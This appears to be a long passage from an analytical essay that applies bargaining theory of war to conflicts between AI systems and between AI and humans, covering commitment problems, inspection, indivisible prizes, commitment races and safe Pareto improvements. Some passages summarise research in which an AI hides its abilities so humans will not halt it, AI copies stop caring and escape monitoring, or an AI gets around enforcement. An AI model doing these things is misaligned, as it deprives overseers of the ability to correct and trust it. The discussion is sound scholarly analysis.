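A might try to prove its good intentions by accepting a large loss in advance. Patell and Guest show why this fails. An aggressive A has even more reason than a well-meaning one to avoid a preventive attack by B, because it expects to exploit its advantage later. It will therefore accept any loss that a well-meaning A would accept, so B learns nothing about A's intentions.

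The penalty has to depend on what A does later. In the model, a penalty can prevent war if it is at least as large as an aggressive A's gain from breaking the promise. Both types of A then keep the promise, so B does not need to know which type it faces. In the example, a strong A that left B with 4.8 would get 15.2 instead of about 9.5, so the penalty would have to reduce A's payoff by at least 5.7.

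A could create such a penalty by giving a hostage, meaning something valuable that it loses if it breaks the treaty. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the owner does not control. The owner could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. However, if A were much stronger, it might take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack B and the host at the same time. And if AI made A vastly richer, losing the chips might no longer matter much to it, so A would have to keep adding to the hostage.

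An automatic mechanism could replace the host. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut the power to A's military data centers if it detected that A had struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that agreement, a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But A would have reason to fool the sensors before attacking, and B could gain by faking an attack by A to trigger the switch.

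A stronger outside party could also enforce the treaty, but A and B would then have to trust that party. Mohseni (2026) makes this point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* about laws meant to protect humans from far more capable AI. Once humans themselves can no longer impose serious penalties on the AI, their safety depends on the values of whoever enforces the law, which may be another AI.

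### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not give up some of its future strength. In his model, two states bargain over a territory and a stock of military resources. Each state's share of these resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period, and the resources have no other use. He proves that war never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

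Suppose A will make the offers once it is strong. If A gives up enough of its forces to hold its future chance of winning at 43.4 percent, B can count on 0.566 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.06 from the next period onward, which is worth 8.6 today. If A also gives B the whole first prize, B gets 9.6 in total and gains nothing by attacking. A gets 10.4, compared with 6.4 from war. B does not have to trust A's future intentions, because A will be too weak to demand more.

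States have often made bargains like this. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held back the fast-growing American fleet in particular, and the signatories destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases cannot be observed, because states that expect a buildup to alarm their rivals never begin it.

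He also explains why such bargains can fail. A state cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as training, morale and knowledge. He thinks this is less serious than it seems, because they matter mainly in combination with material strength, and the state can give up more of that instead. The same might work for AI systems, since A could hardly prove that it had forgotten a better algorithm but could give up enough computing capacity to cancel the advantage. A harder case is strength that comes in large units, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. The rising side may then have to choose between giving up too little to satisfy its rival and giving up so much that it is in danger itself.

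Bargaining is also harder when the source of power is valuable in itself, as territory and computing capacity are. Fearon found that small concessions could then keep the peace if power changed smoothly. Chadefaux shows that this result depends on both sides valuing the future equally. A declining side that cares about the future needs a large concession now, but an impatient rising side will not give up much today for later gains. War can follow if small changes in what they are dividing shift power enough. Two AI systems might value the future differently if, for example, one expected its developer to replace it soon.

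If A weakens itself to reassure B, it also becomes weaker against C, and this loss may be worse for A than a war with B. Concessions can also be dangerous for the leaders who make them. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi was shot in 1930, after his government signed a naval treaty that many in the army and on the right saw as treason. A new leader, or a new owner of an AI system, could also reverse the concession.

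A commitment problem can remain even if nobody's power changes. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, describe wars in which one side fights to keep something for as long as the war lasts. The Tamil Tigers lost Sri Lanka's civil war but ruled their own territory for more than two decades first. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of eventually winning but would hold only 10 percent of the prize during the war, and each side loses the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize in each period of fighting. A is patient and puts 90 percent of its weight on what happens after the war, while B puts 30 percent there. War is worth as much to A as a permanent share of 81.5 percent, and as much to B as one of 62.5 percent. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no fixed split can satisfy both. Both would prefer that B keep its 90 percent for as long as the war would have lasted and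 then hand most of it over, but B would refuse to hand it over when the time came.

### When inspection makes a promise unnecessary

If A gives up its forces, it might later rebuild them. B does not need A's promise not to rebuild if B can see the rebuilding in time to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive war deters arming in this way when the rival can observe it. The model also covers imperfect inspection.

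Suppose a new weapon would shift 0.4 of a prize from B to A. Building it would cost A 0.1, and a preventive war would destroy 0.2. A wants the weapon if B will do nothing, and B prefers to attack if it sees A building one. Inspection never raises a false alarm but may miss a real program.

| Chance that inspection detects arming | Chance that A arms | Chance of war | Share of wars in which A had not armed |
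| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| Just under 75% | 80% | 60% | Almost none |
| 75% or more | 0 | 0 | No wars |

At 75 percent, A's average gain from trying to arm in secret is at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which only covers the cost of the weapon, so A does not try. Below 75 percent, being predictable would put either side at a disadvantage, so A sometimes arms and B sometimes attacks without evidence. Improving inspection from nothing to just under 75 percent lowers the chance of war by only 15 percentage points, but reaching 75 percent lowers it to zero.

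Neither side has bound itself to anything here, so B's threat has to be believable. If a preventive war would destroy more than 0.4, B would rather accept A's new weapon, and A would arm openly without being attacked. B may make the same choice if an attack would only briefly delay A's program. More effective attacks strengthen deterrence, but when inspection is poor, they also make a state more likely to attack rivals that are not arming, as Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*.

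Kocher stresses in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that the argument requires military investments to be fully observable and slow to pay off. Large data centers meet both conditions fairly well. A better algorithm may not, since A might run it on existing hardware almost as soon as it was ready. B could see the improvement in A's code and still be too late to respond.

### Shifts that nobody chooses

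Deterrence also fails if the side that is growing stronger cannot stop. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) consider it exceedingly rare for economic growth to cause large, rapid shifts in power between states. Kocher gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose growth in the 1980s did not threaten the United States because neither turned its new wealth into a powerful military.

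AI systems may find it harder to separate the two. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous abilities can emerge as a by-product of general improvement, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. If A's developer keeps training it for commercial reasons, A may become a military threat without anyone deciding to arm it. B's threat to attack can prevent this only if it reaches someone who can stop the training. A discovery by an outside laboratory could also help one side more than the other without a decision by either.

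Bas and Coe study a similar situation, the spread of new weapons technology. In their model, war is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting the technology first, and when both sides fear that war will follow once one of them has it. Their examples include the spread of muskets in New Zealand before colonization.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that the standard models predict too many wars because they assume states can foresee changes in power. States that have to estimate these changes from past and present capabilities fight less often, so inspection might make war more likely by removing this uncertainty.

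### Promises from a much stronger side

Patell and Guest consider the hardest version of the problem, in which one state gains a decisive advantage over all the others. Besides hostages and automatic penalties, they propose steps the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. They don't expect any one of these to be enough. If rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them, they think a credible promise would be difficult even with all these measures combined. In the realistic case, where rivals are unsure of both, they think modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

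Only part of this applies to two AI systems that can read each other. B could see whether A currently wants to exploit an advantage, whereas America's rivals can only guess whether America does. But some of the proposed measures rely on voters or legislators who would punish a broken promise, and an AI system might not answer to anyone who would do that. The more hopeful case also depends on rivals being unsure who will become dominant. If B can read A well enough to be sure that A will, peace depends on whether A's restraint will last, and retraining might quickly change an AI system's aims.

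Mohseni examines what a much weaker side can expect even without war. In his model, humans and an AI divide a stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them a share no larger than the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy in a conflict. If these fractions are 10 and 5 percent, humans get at most 15 percent of the resources. If they need 20 percent to live as well as they did before AI, a peaceful bargain leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed. Mohseni assumes without proof that both fractions shrink as AI becomes more capable.

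Humans who foresee this may halt the AI's development while they still can, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. Mohseni proves that the AI can prevent this loss by binding itself early to how the benefits will later be divided. If it waits, the terms will reflect its greater bargaining power, and it may be able to get around whatever is supposed to enforce them.

An AI that cares about humans may later stop caring. Suppose its copies multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and caring copies give humans a tenth of theirs. Copies that give nothing will spread unless they can expect to lose at least a tenth of their resources as punishment. If the AI's own copies do the monitoring, this protection fails once enough of them have stopped caring.

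The bargaining argument applies equally if the weaker side is another AI system. B's share would depend on how much A still needed B and how much damage B could do. Reading only one copy of A would not be enough, because B would also have to worry about the others. But B has some advantages that humans lack. It might be able to copy A's improvements, and full inspection would stop A from hiding how capable it had become. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that cares about humans may hide its abilities if it expects them to halt it.

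His comparison with life before AI is harder to apply to two AI systems, because there may never have been a time when one existed without the other. A bad bargain for B also doesn't mean that war is likely, since a very weak B would usually do better to accept poor terms than to fight.

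## Would a prize that cannot be divided still cause war?

Even a very weak B can accept a small share of a prize if the prize can be divided, but some prizes may be indivisible. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists things that AI systems might bargain over, including computing capacity, which is easy to divide, and the written specification for a successor that both sides train together. A clause in the specification about whose orders the successor follows when the two sides disagree seems to allow only one winner.

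Suppose A and B both want a prize of this kind, worth 1 to whoever gets it. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 percent of the prize's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they could split the prize, both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.48 and 0.68 to war. But if one side must get everything, the other gets nothing and would rather fight, even if each knows the other's strength perfectly.

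### Ways around indivisibility

Fearon finds this explanation coherent but seldom convincing, and points to several ways around the problem. A could take the prize and pay B something worth between 0.32 and 0.52. Paying in instalments would give B a reason not to take the money and then attack. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

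States can also link two disputes, so that the side that gives way on one gets what it wants on the other. If they have nothing to trade, they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars between their families by using lotteries to hand out construction contracts.

States often fail to do any of this. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates alternate. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work within Spain. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for rulers in the 17th century. Fearon concludes that disputes usually become all-or-nothing because of something other than the prize itself, often domestic politics.

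### War as an expensive lottery

Powell makes a stronger argument, which works even if the two sides cannot divide the prize or trade anything for it. War gives each side some chance of winning the whole prize, but destroys part of its value. A and B could draw lots with the same odds instead.

| | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A draw that A wins 60 percent of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 |

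Both sides prefer to war any draw that gives A a 48 to 68 percent chance of getting the whole prize. This is the same range as for A's share when the prize could be divided.

The argument also covers more complicated conflicts. If a long war would eventually give A the prize with probability p, after destroying a fraction d of its value, the war is worth p(1 − d) to A. A random draw with the same odds destroys nothing, so it is worth p. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties save money by choosing binding arbitration over a trial, if their chances are about the same in each.

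The two sides have to agree on the odds, however. If their estimates are as far apart as in the earlier example of conflicting beliefs, no draw will satisfy both, just as no split did. Inspection might remove the disagreement. If it were complete enough for both to foresee the winner, they wouldn't need a draw, because the side certain to lose would gain nothing by fighting.

Powell credits Fearon with the point that the same reasoning applies to agents that like risk. If A and B each value a share x of the prize at x², war is worth 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384 to A and 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256 to B. Even if the prize were divisible, A would want at least 62 percent of it and B at least 51 percent, so no split would satisfy both. The draw is still worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, because each ends up with either everything or nothing.

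Clifton lists risk-seeking among the conflict-prone preferences because it makes agents more willing to risk losses from conflict. This preference is most dangerous when agents have no less harmful way to gamble.

### Why the loser might fight anyway

The loser of the draw gets nothing, but could still get 0.32 by fighting if it is B, or 0.48 if it is A. Unless something makes the loser accept the result, the draw only delays the war. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site.

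The loser of the draw will usually be tempted to fight. A offers B a draw only because B can threaten to fight, and B can make the same threat after losing. If B had nothing to gain by fighting, A could have just taken the prize.

A divisible prize doesn't have this problem, because if A and B split it evenly, each has 0.5, which is more than either could get by attacking afterwards. So as long as the balance of power is stable, knowing each other's strength and preferences can be enough to keep the peace. If the prize is indivisible, the two sides also need a way to bind the loser. Powell therefore classifies indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war, which reduces Fearon's three causes to two.

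If A and B can award the prize repeatedly, they sometimes don't need a way to bind the loser of a draw. In the earlier model of repeated prizes, the discount factor is 0.95 and the total value is 20. If A and B draw lots each time with the same 60–40 odds and A loses one draw, it can still expect 0.95 × 0.6 × 20 = 11.4 from later draws, compared with 9.6 from war. If B loses, it can expect 7.6 from later draws, compared with 6.4 from war. Either loser therefore does better to wait for the next draw than to fight.

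With these odds, this works whenever the discount factor is above 1 − d, the share of the prizes that would survive a war. It can fail if holding the prize makes its owner stronger, and it doesn't help when the first award is final, as it might be for a successor that nobody could later replace.

### Drawing lots between programs

For a single draw, A and B need a random signal that neither controls and a loser that has to accept the result. Program games provide both by assumption. In one version of the game that Cooper and colleagues study, every program receives the same sequence of random numbers. A's program could claim the prize if the first number is below 0.6 and give it up otherwise, provided that B's program does the opposite. B cannot back out after losing, because the program it has already submitted makes the move.

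If the owners could still replace their programs after a loss, the draw would help even if the loser did not always honor the result. Suppose the loser honors it half the time, and otherwise the two sides fight the war they would have fought anyway. A then expects 0.54 and B expects 0.36, both more than they would expect without the draw. Misplaced trust does more harm in a preventive war, where the declining side loses its best chance to fight. It would also do more harm here if one side used the draw as cover for a surprise attack.

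If the agents can bind themselves but have no shared signal, they can only randomize separately. Suppose A claims the prize 85 percent of the time and B claims it 80 percent of the time. They still fight whenever both claim it, which happens 68 percent of the time. The expected payoffs are about 0.50 for A and 0.34 for B, barely better than war.

A and B could create a signal themselves by each contributing a secret number, as in Kalai and colleagues' lottery, but this is harder when they can read each other. Suppose A wins if the result is below 0.6. If B can see that A's number is 0.7, B can choose 0.2 to bring the total to 0.9 and win. Many programs produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value, so anyone who can read both can predict the numbers.

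The agents therefore must hide their numbers until both have chosen, or use a physical event that neither can predict or influence. Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid the problem because their random numbers come from outside the source code.

A and B also have to bind themselves before the draw, since neither would agree to a draw it knew it had lost. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, similarly argues that some deals about what happens after AGI arrives would benefit everyone but depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so the parties have to make them before they learn more.

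### What makes a prize indivisible?

Land can be divided almost anywhere, yet rivals often treat a territory as impossible to divide. Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that as a dispute gets older, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries and find it harder to think of anything that could replace it.

Stacie Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) puts more weight on how politicians justify their claims. They choose arguments that will give them an advantage in negotiations, but arguments that appeal to some groups and not others can trap both sides in positions where neither can recognize the other's claim as legitimate. Goddard argues that Ulster became indivisible in this way during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and that this was not inevitable. In a summary of her later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009),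 she adds that most of these politicians are not trying to start an intractable conflict.

If people made a territory indivisible, they might be able to make it divisible again. Monica Toft, another political scientist, replies that this is a reason for hope only if beliefs about indivisibility are fairly easy to change. They do sometimes change. Sosis points out in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that Israeli governments had proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, but Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. Even holy sites can be shared. In *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, Hayden (2018) disputes Hassner's view that they are indivisible by nature, citing places in India that Hindus and Muslims have shared.

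Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some prizes than others, but argues that this doesn't explain war, because both sides would still do better to draw lots for the prize and avoid the damage of fighting. His argument is less convincing if the beliefs that prevent them from dividing the prize also prevent them from drawing lots for it. A government that has told its citizens that a city is theirs by right may be willing to risk losing it in a war but not in a coin toss. Norlen (2003), in *Sacred Stones & Religious Nuts*, calls stakes "absolute" when the parties will neither exchange them for something else, such as security, nor accept compensation.

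By inspecting each other's goals, two AI systems might find ways to divide a prize that they could not find from each other's demands alone. Sosis argues that people's idea of a sacred land is abstract and may not closely match the ground in dispute, so they can keep the idea whole while dividing the ground. Similarly, A might demand an entire data center when its goal requires only that nobody interrupt its work. If B could read that goal, it could offer A guaranteed use of half the machines.

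Mutual transparency would not free politicians from the kind of trap Goddard describes. If A negotiates for a government that cannot back down in front of its supporters, B can read A's instructions and still have nothing acceptable to offer.

### Could an AI system refuse to draw lots?

An agent that refuses every side payment might still accept a lottery for the prize. Suppose A and B each want the prize above everything else and consider the costs of war only when two options give them the same chance of getting it. Neither is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, because the standard theory assumes that some other benefit could make up for a small enough reduction in that chance. Suppose also that A would win a war 60 percent of the time and that war would not damage the prize. Both would then prefer a lottery that A wins exactly 60 percent of the time, because it gives each side the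 same chance as war and avoids the costs.

But no other odds would be acceptable to both sides, so the bargaining range is a single point. If A thinks it has a 61 percent chance of winning and B thinks A has a 60 percent chance, no draw satisfies both. Inspection would be especially valuable to agents like these, since even a tiny disagreement could lead to war. They would have more room to agree if war might destroy the prize, because fighting would then reduce each side's chance of getting it.

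Powell's argument doesn't require the agents to maximize expected utility, because a random draw gives each side the same chance of winning as war, without the destruction. An agent that exaggerated small probabilities, for example, would still have reason to prefer the draw, as long as it cared only about the possible results and how likely they were.

An agent might also care about how it came to lose. Suppose A sees staking the prize on a draw as a betrayal, and dislikes this as much as losing 0.15 of the prize. The draw is then worth only 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to A, so A prefers war at 0.48. A can still be an expected-utility maximizer, because expected-utility theory restricts how an agent weighs probabilities but not what it values. If B feels the same way, it values the draw at 0.25 and also prefers war. A shared signal and a perfectly reliable commitment would not help at these odds,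 because neither side wants the draw.

A fixed rule could have the same effect. A developer might train an AI system never to consent to any arrangement under which it could lose control of its government's weapons. The system would refuse a draw, but it could still lose the weapons in a war, because that would not require its consent. Clifton's list of causes assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so it may not cover a system that follows such a rule regardless of the consequences. DiGiovanni's more recent model drops this assumption.

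B could learn from the system's code that the refusal was not a bluff. B would then have to give up the prize or fight, unless it could persuade the developer to change the rule.

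## Can agents that read each other still make incompatible demands?

If A and B both refuse to draw lots, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. They can also fight when many settlements would satisfy them both, because each side prefers a different one and they may commit to different ones before either has read the other's commitment.

In the earlier example, A and B are dividing $100, and war is worth $30 to each. Suppose each can either insist on $60 or be ready to accept $40.

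| | B insists | B accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A insists | $30 each, after a war | A gets $60, B gets $40 |
| A accepts | A gets $40, B gets $60 | $50 each |

Let q be the chance that B insists. Insisting is then worth 30q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 30q to A, and accepting is worth 40q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 10q. A does better by insisting whenever q is below one-half. The game has the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

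There are three equilibria. In two of them, one side insists and the other accepts, so there is no war. In the third, each side insists half the time, and they fight a quarter of the time. Each then gets $45 on average, $5 less than from an even split.

In equilibrium, each side is right about how likely the other is to insist. If both mistakenly put this chance at 40 percent, insisting is worth $48 to each and accepting is worth $46, so both insist and war is certain. This can happen even if they know each other's strength and preferences perfectly and are wrong only about what the other has committed to.

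### When reading comes too late

In a program game, the owners choose their programs before either program reads the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how this can lead to conflict. Its example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting, but it works equally well with the $100.

A flexible program could accept $40 from any program that always insists on $60, and insist on $60 against every other program. It would get $60 from programs that give way and avoid fighting those that never do. If A expects B to submit this flexible program, A does best by submitting one that always insists, which will get $60. If B also expects A to submit the flexible program, both submit programs that always insist, and they fight. Each program can read the other's full code, but neither has instructions to respond to it.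 Two flexible programs would also fight, because each insists against any program that doesn't always insist.

Reading would help if B could read A's program before choosing its own. B would see that A was going to insist, so it would accept $40 instead of fighting for $30. This would prevent the war, but B would get the worse deal because it chose second. Reading would also help if both owners had already settled on the same rule, such as splitting evenly with any program that does likewise. That rule can be an equilibrium, but so can rules that favor A or B, and the owners would still have to choose among them.

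DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes how two AI systems, A and B, might make incompatible demands even if they can read each other. Each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has built. Both may therefore lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same. A could instead promise to lower its demand if B's turned out to be incompatible, but that would give B a good reason to demand more.

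### Is this a good explanation of war?

Fearon suggested to Powell in private correspondence that coordination problems might also explain war. Powell doubted it. He had in mind games like the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but each will hunt hares if he expects the other to. Powell thinks the existence of a worse equilibrium is "at best a weak resolution" of the puzzle of war unless there is a convincing theory of why players would end up in it.

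This doubt is weaker when the two sides want different settlements. In the $100 example, the equilibrium with some risk of war gives each side $45, so whichever side would get $40 in a peaceful equilibrium prefers the risk. Both would do better by tossing a coin for the $60 share, but a side confident of getting $60 anyway has no reason to agree to a coin toss.

A more basic reply is that rational agents need not be in equilibrium, since their beliefs about each other may be wrong. Critch and colleagues add a reason that applies especially to readable programs. If designers cannot foresee the result of even one game between their programs, it makes little sense to assume the designers are in equilibrium with each other. A 2026 post summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview argues that researchers should ask what beliefs the agents could hold, rather than assume an equilibrium.

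None of this shows that such wars would be common. Agents that bargained with each other repeatedly could learn how likely the other was to insist, and would tend to correct the mistake. They could not learn this if their first failure to agree destroyed one of them.

### The race to commit first

Choosing second puts B at a disadvantage, so both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead AI systems to make disastrous commitments. The argument applies to agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent gives way when it believes the other side's commitment, because $40 is better than $30. It also makes such a commitment itself if it expects the other side to give way. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at nearly the same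 time, they crash.

An agent has the advantage of going "first" if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, and the other learns about its commitment before choosing. The agent with this advantage may not be the one that commits earlier in time. Each agent therefore wants the other to read it, but has a reason to avoid reading the other. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little.

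Even well-intentioned agents may make incompatible demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than a side would get under the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard proposals for a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

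The two solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose war would leave A and B with exactly $30 each, and B has no use for more than $54. A can gain at most $40 and B at most $24. The Nash solution is an even split, which gives each side a gain of $20. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $55 and B $45, so that each gets five-eighths of its largest possible gain. If A has bound itself to fight for $55 and B for $50, they will go to war over $5. Each can read the other's rule and see that it is a sincerely held and respectable standard of fairness, but both are still bound by their own commitments.

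Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI systems could make this mistake, because they may face pressure to commit early before they are wise enough to resist it. They could also make lifelong commitments by changing their code, which people cannot do. Threats are fairly rare among people partly because victims retaliate and bullies get a bad reputation, but these restraints may be weaker for AI systems. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

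### Can agents resist unfair demands without always fighting?

Clifton mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that agents with different standards of fairness refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose B considers $50 fair and A demands $60. If B accepts with probability p and otherwise fights, A expects 30 + 30p dollars. B can keep this below $50 by accepting slightly less than two-thirds of the time. If A demands only $55, B can accept almost 80 percent of the time, so a smaller disagreement about fairness leads to a smaller risk of war.

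This removes A's reason to demand more than $50, provided A knows B's policy before choosing its demand. If A has already committed to demanding $60 because it expected B to give in, the two will still go to war a little more than a third of the time. B's policy is also a commitment, so B has the same reason as A to adopt it early.

Clifton also mentions the norm-adaptive policies of Stastny and colleagues, which can follow more than one standard of fairness. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, one adaptive agent would be enough to prevent the war, because it could accept the other's standard. But if A knows that B will adapt, A has a reason to insist on whichever standard gives it more.

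*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent not simulate its rival until it has made its own commitments, so that the rival's commitments don't influence it. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest claim that remains is that, if both sides have already raced to make commitments, the method might keep a small overlap in their demands from turning into a disaster.

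The race also depends on agents expecting others to give way. In the $100 example, insisting stops being profitable once at least half of an agent's likely opponents would insist too. A reputation for stubbornness could therefore discourage new demands, but it would not change demands that other agents had already bound themselves to.

### Making failure less costly

Clifton suggests that agents could agree on a backup bargaining process in case their commitments turn out to be incompatible, and on another in case that fails. But they could make incompatible demands at each stage. A safe Pareto improvement is a backup meant to avoid this. It changes how agents bargain so that no agent ends up worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

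The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An AI system with a surrogate goal responds to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to threats against its owner. An opponent can then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody suffers if it is carried out.

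Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the more general idea in 2022. They considered owners who leave bargaining to representatives and cannot assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. These owners may be unable to agree on a settlement because each may hope that its own representative will win, but they can agree to change the game if every possible result becomes better for both.

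*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. A and B can each dare or swerve. B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B never concedes, because swerving is always better for B. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so both could gain if A made a side payment to B for conceding.

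A and B each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already bound themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they write.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both write "dare" | −9 each | −2 each |
| Only one writes "dare" | 5 for that side, 1 for the other | 5 for that side, 3 for the other |
| Both write "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each |

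If only A writes "dare", for example, B concedes and A gives B 3 of its payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times out of 12 and otherwise both swerve. They keep some risk of crashing because daring would be much more tempting without it. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This halves the difference in payoff between daring and swerving without reversing it, so each side should choose as it would have in the original game. Each can see that the agreement is an improvement without predicting what the other will do.

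Side payments alone cannot do this in the $100 example, because every peaceful outcome already divides the full $100. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. A and B commit that if both insist, they will keep $30 each and pay the outsider the other $40 instead of fighting. An outsider who expects this to happen a quarter of the time should be willing to pay up to $10 for the contract. If it pays the full $10, A and B get $5 each, which raises their average payoff from $45 to $50. Each gets the extra $5 whatever it demands, so neither has a new reason to insist. The outsider must have no way to influence the bargaining, since it profits when both insist.

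Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing side payments made improvements of this type much more common and much larger. But side payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

Other recent work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, so they might not need to read each other's code in advance. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which game others will play, and shows how to sometimes identify the better game without predicting how they would play either one.

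### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that do assign probabilities to what others will do. In their simplest design, each owner submits a program with two parts. One is a default, which is how the owner would have bargained anyway. The other is a rule that proposes a replacement for any wasteful outcome, which must leave both sides at least as well off. The program then works as follows:

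1. It checks whether the other program is also built to renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. It compares the replacements that the two programs propose for that outcome. If they are the same, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise, it plays its default.

If both defaults insist on $60, the programs can avoid the war only if they propose exactly the same replacement. But each might propose one that favors itself, which would recreate the original problem. Researchers call this the selection problem.

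The second design lets each program list every replacement it would accept. If the lists overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome on both lists that cannot be improved for both sides. A program's list can depend on the other program, so A can offer a modest fallback to a stubborn opponent without losing a better result against a generous one.

A can safely add, as a fallback, any outcome that gives B exactly the $40 B would get by giving in and gives A between $40 and $60. B can do the same with the roles reversed. The two sets of fallbacks overlap only at $40 each, which A and B could reach on average by tossing a coin between an even split and war. This is still wasteful, but it is better than the $30 that each would get if war were certain. A risks little by offering the fallback, because B gets no more from it than from accepting A's demand.

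DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no owner expects to do worse by adding this fallback. If all owners add it, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, without having to agree on what is fair. They also show that agents cannot always be relied on to do better than this minimum.

The value of this guarantee depends on how much the agents can demand. If A and B could each demand $70, the lowest efficient payoff would be $30, which is no better than war. The guarantee is most useful when fighting is far worse than giving in completely, such as when war would ruin both sides.

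The result also depends on what the owners believe about each other. Each must be certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if no renegotiation takes place, they will treat its program just as they would have treated its default. Each must also be certain that adding the fallback will not cause the other side to withdraw an offer that A or B would have liked better. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because the fallback does not let the other side gain by responding more harshly. The proof also requires owners to choose their programs independently, and to include the fallback when they expect to do equally well without it.

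### Would a safety net encourage higher demands?

A fallback improves the result of any given pair of demands, but it can also change the demands, much as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. With a fallback of $40, an agent that insists gets $60 if the other accepts and $40 if the other insists. An agent that accepts gets $50 or $40 in the same two cases. Insisting is now never worse than accepting, so both agents may insist every time and get $40 each, which is less than the $45 they averaged in the equilibrium where they sometimes fought.

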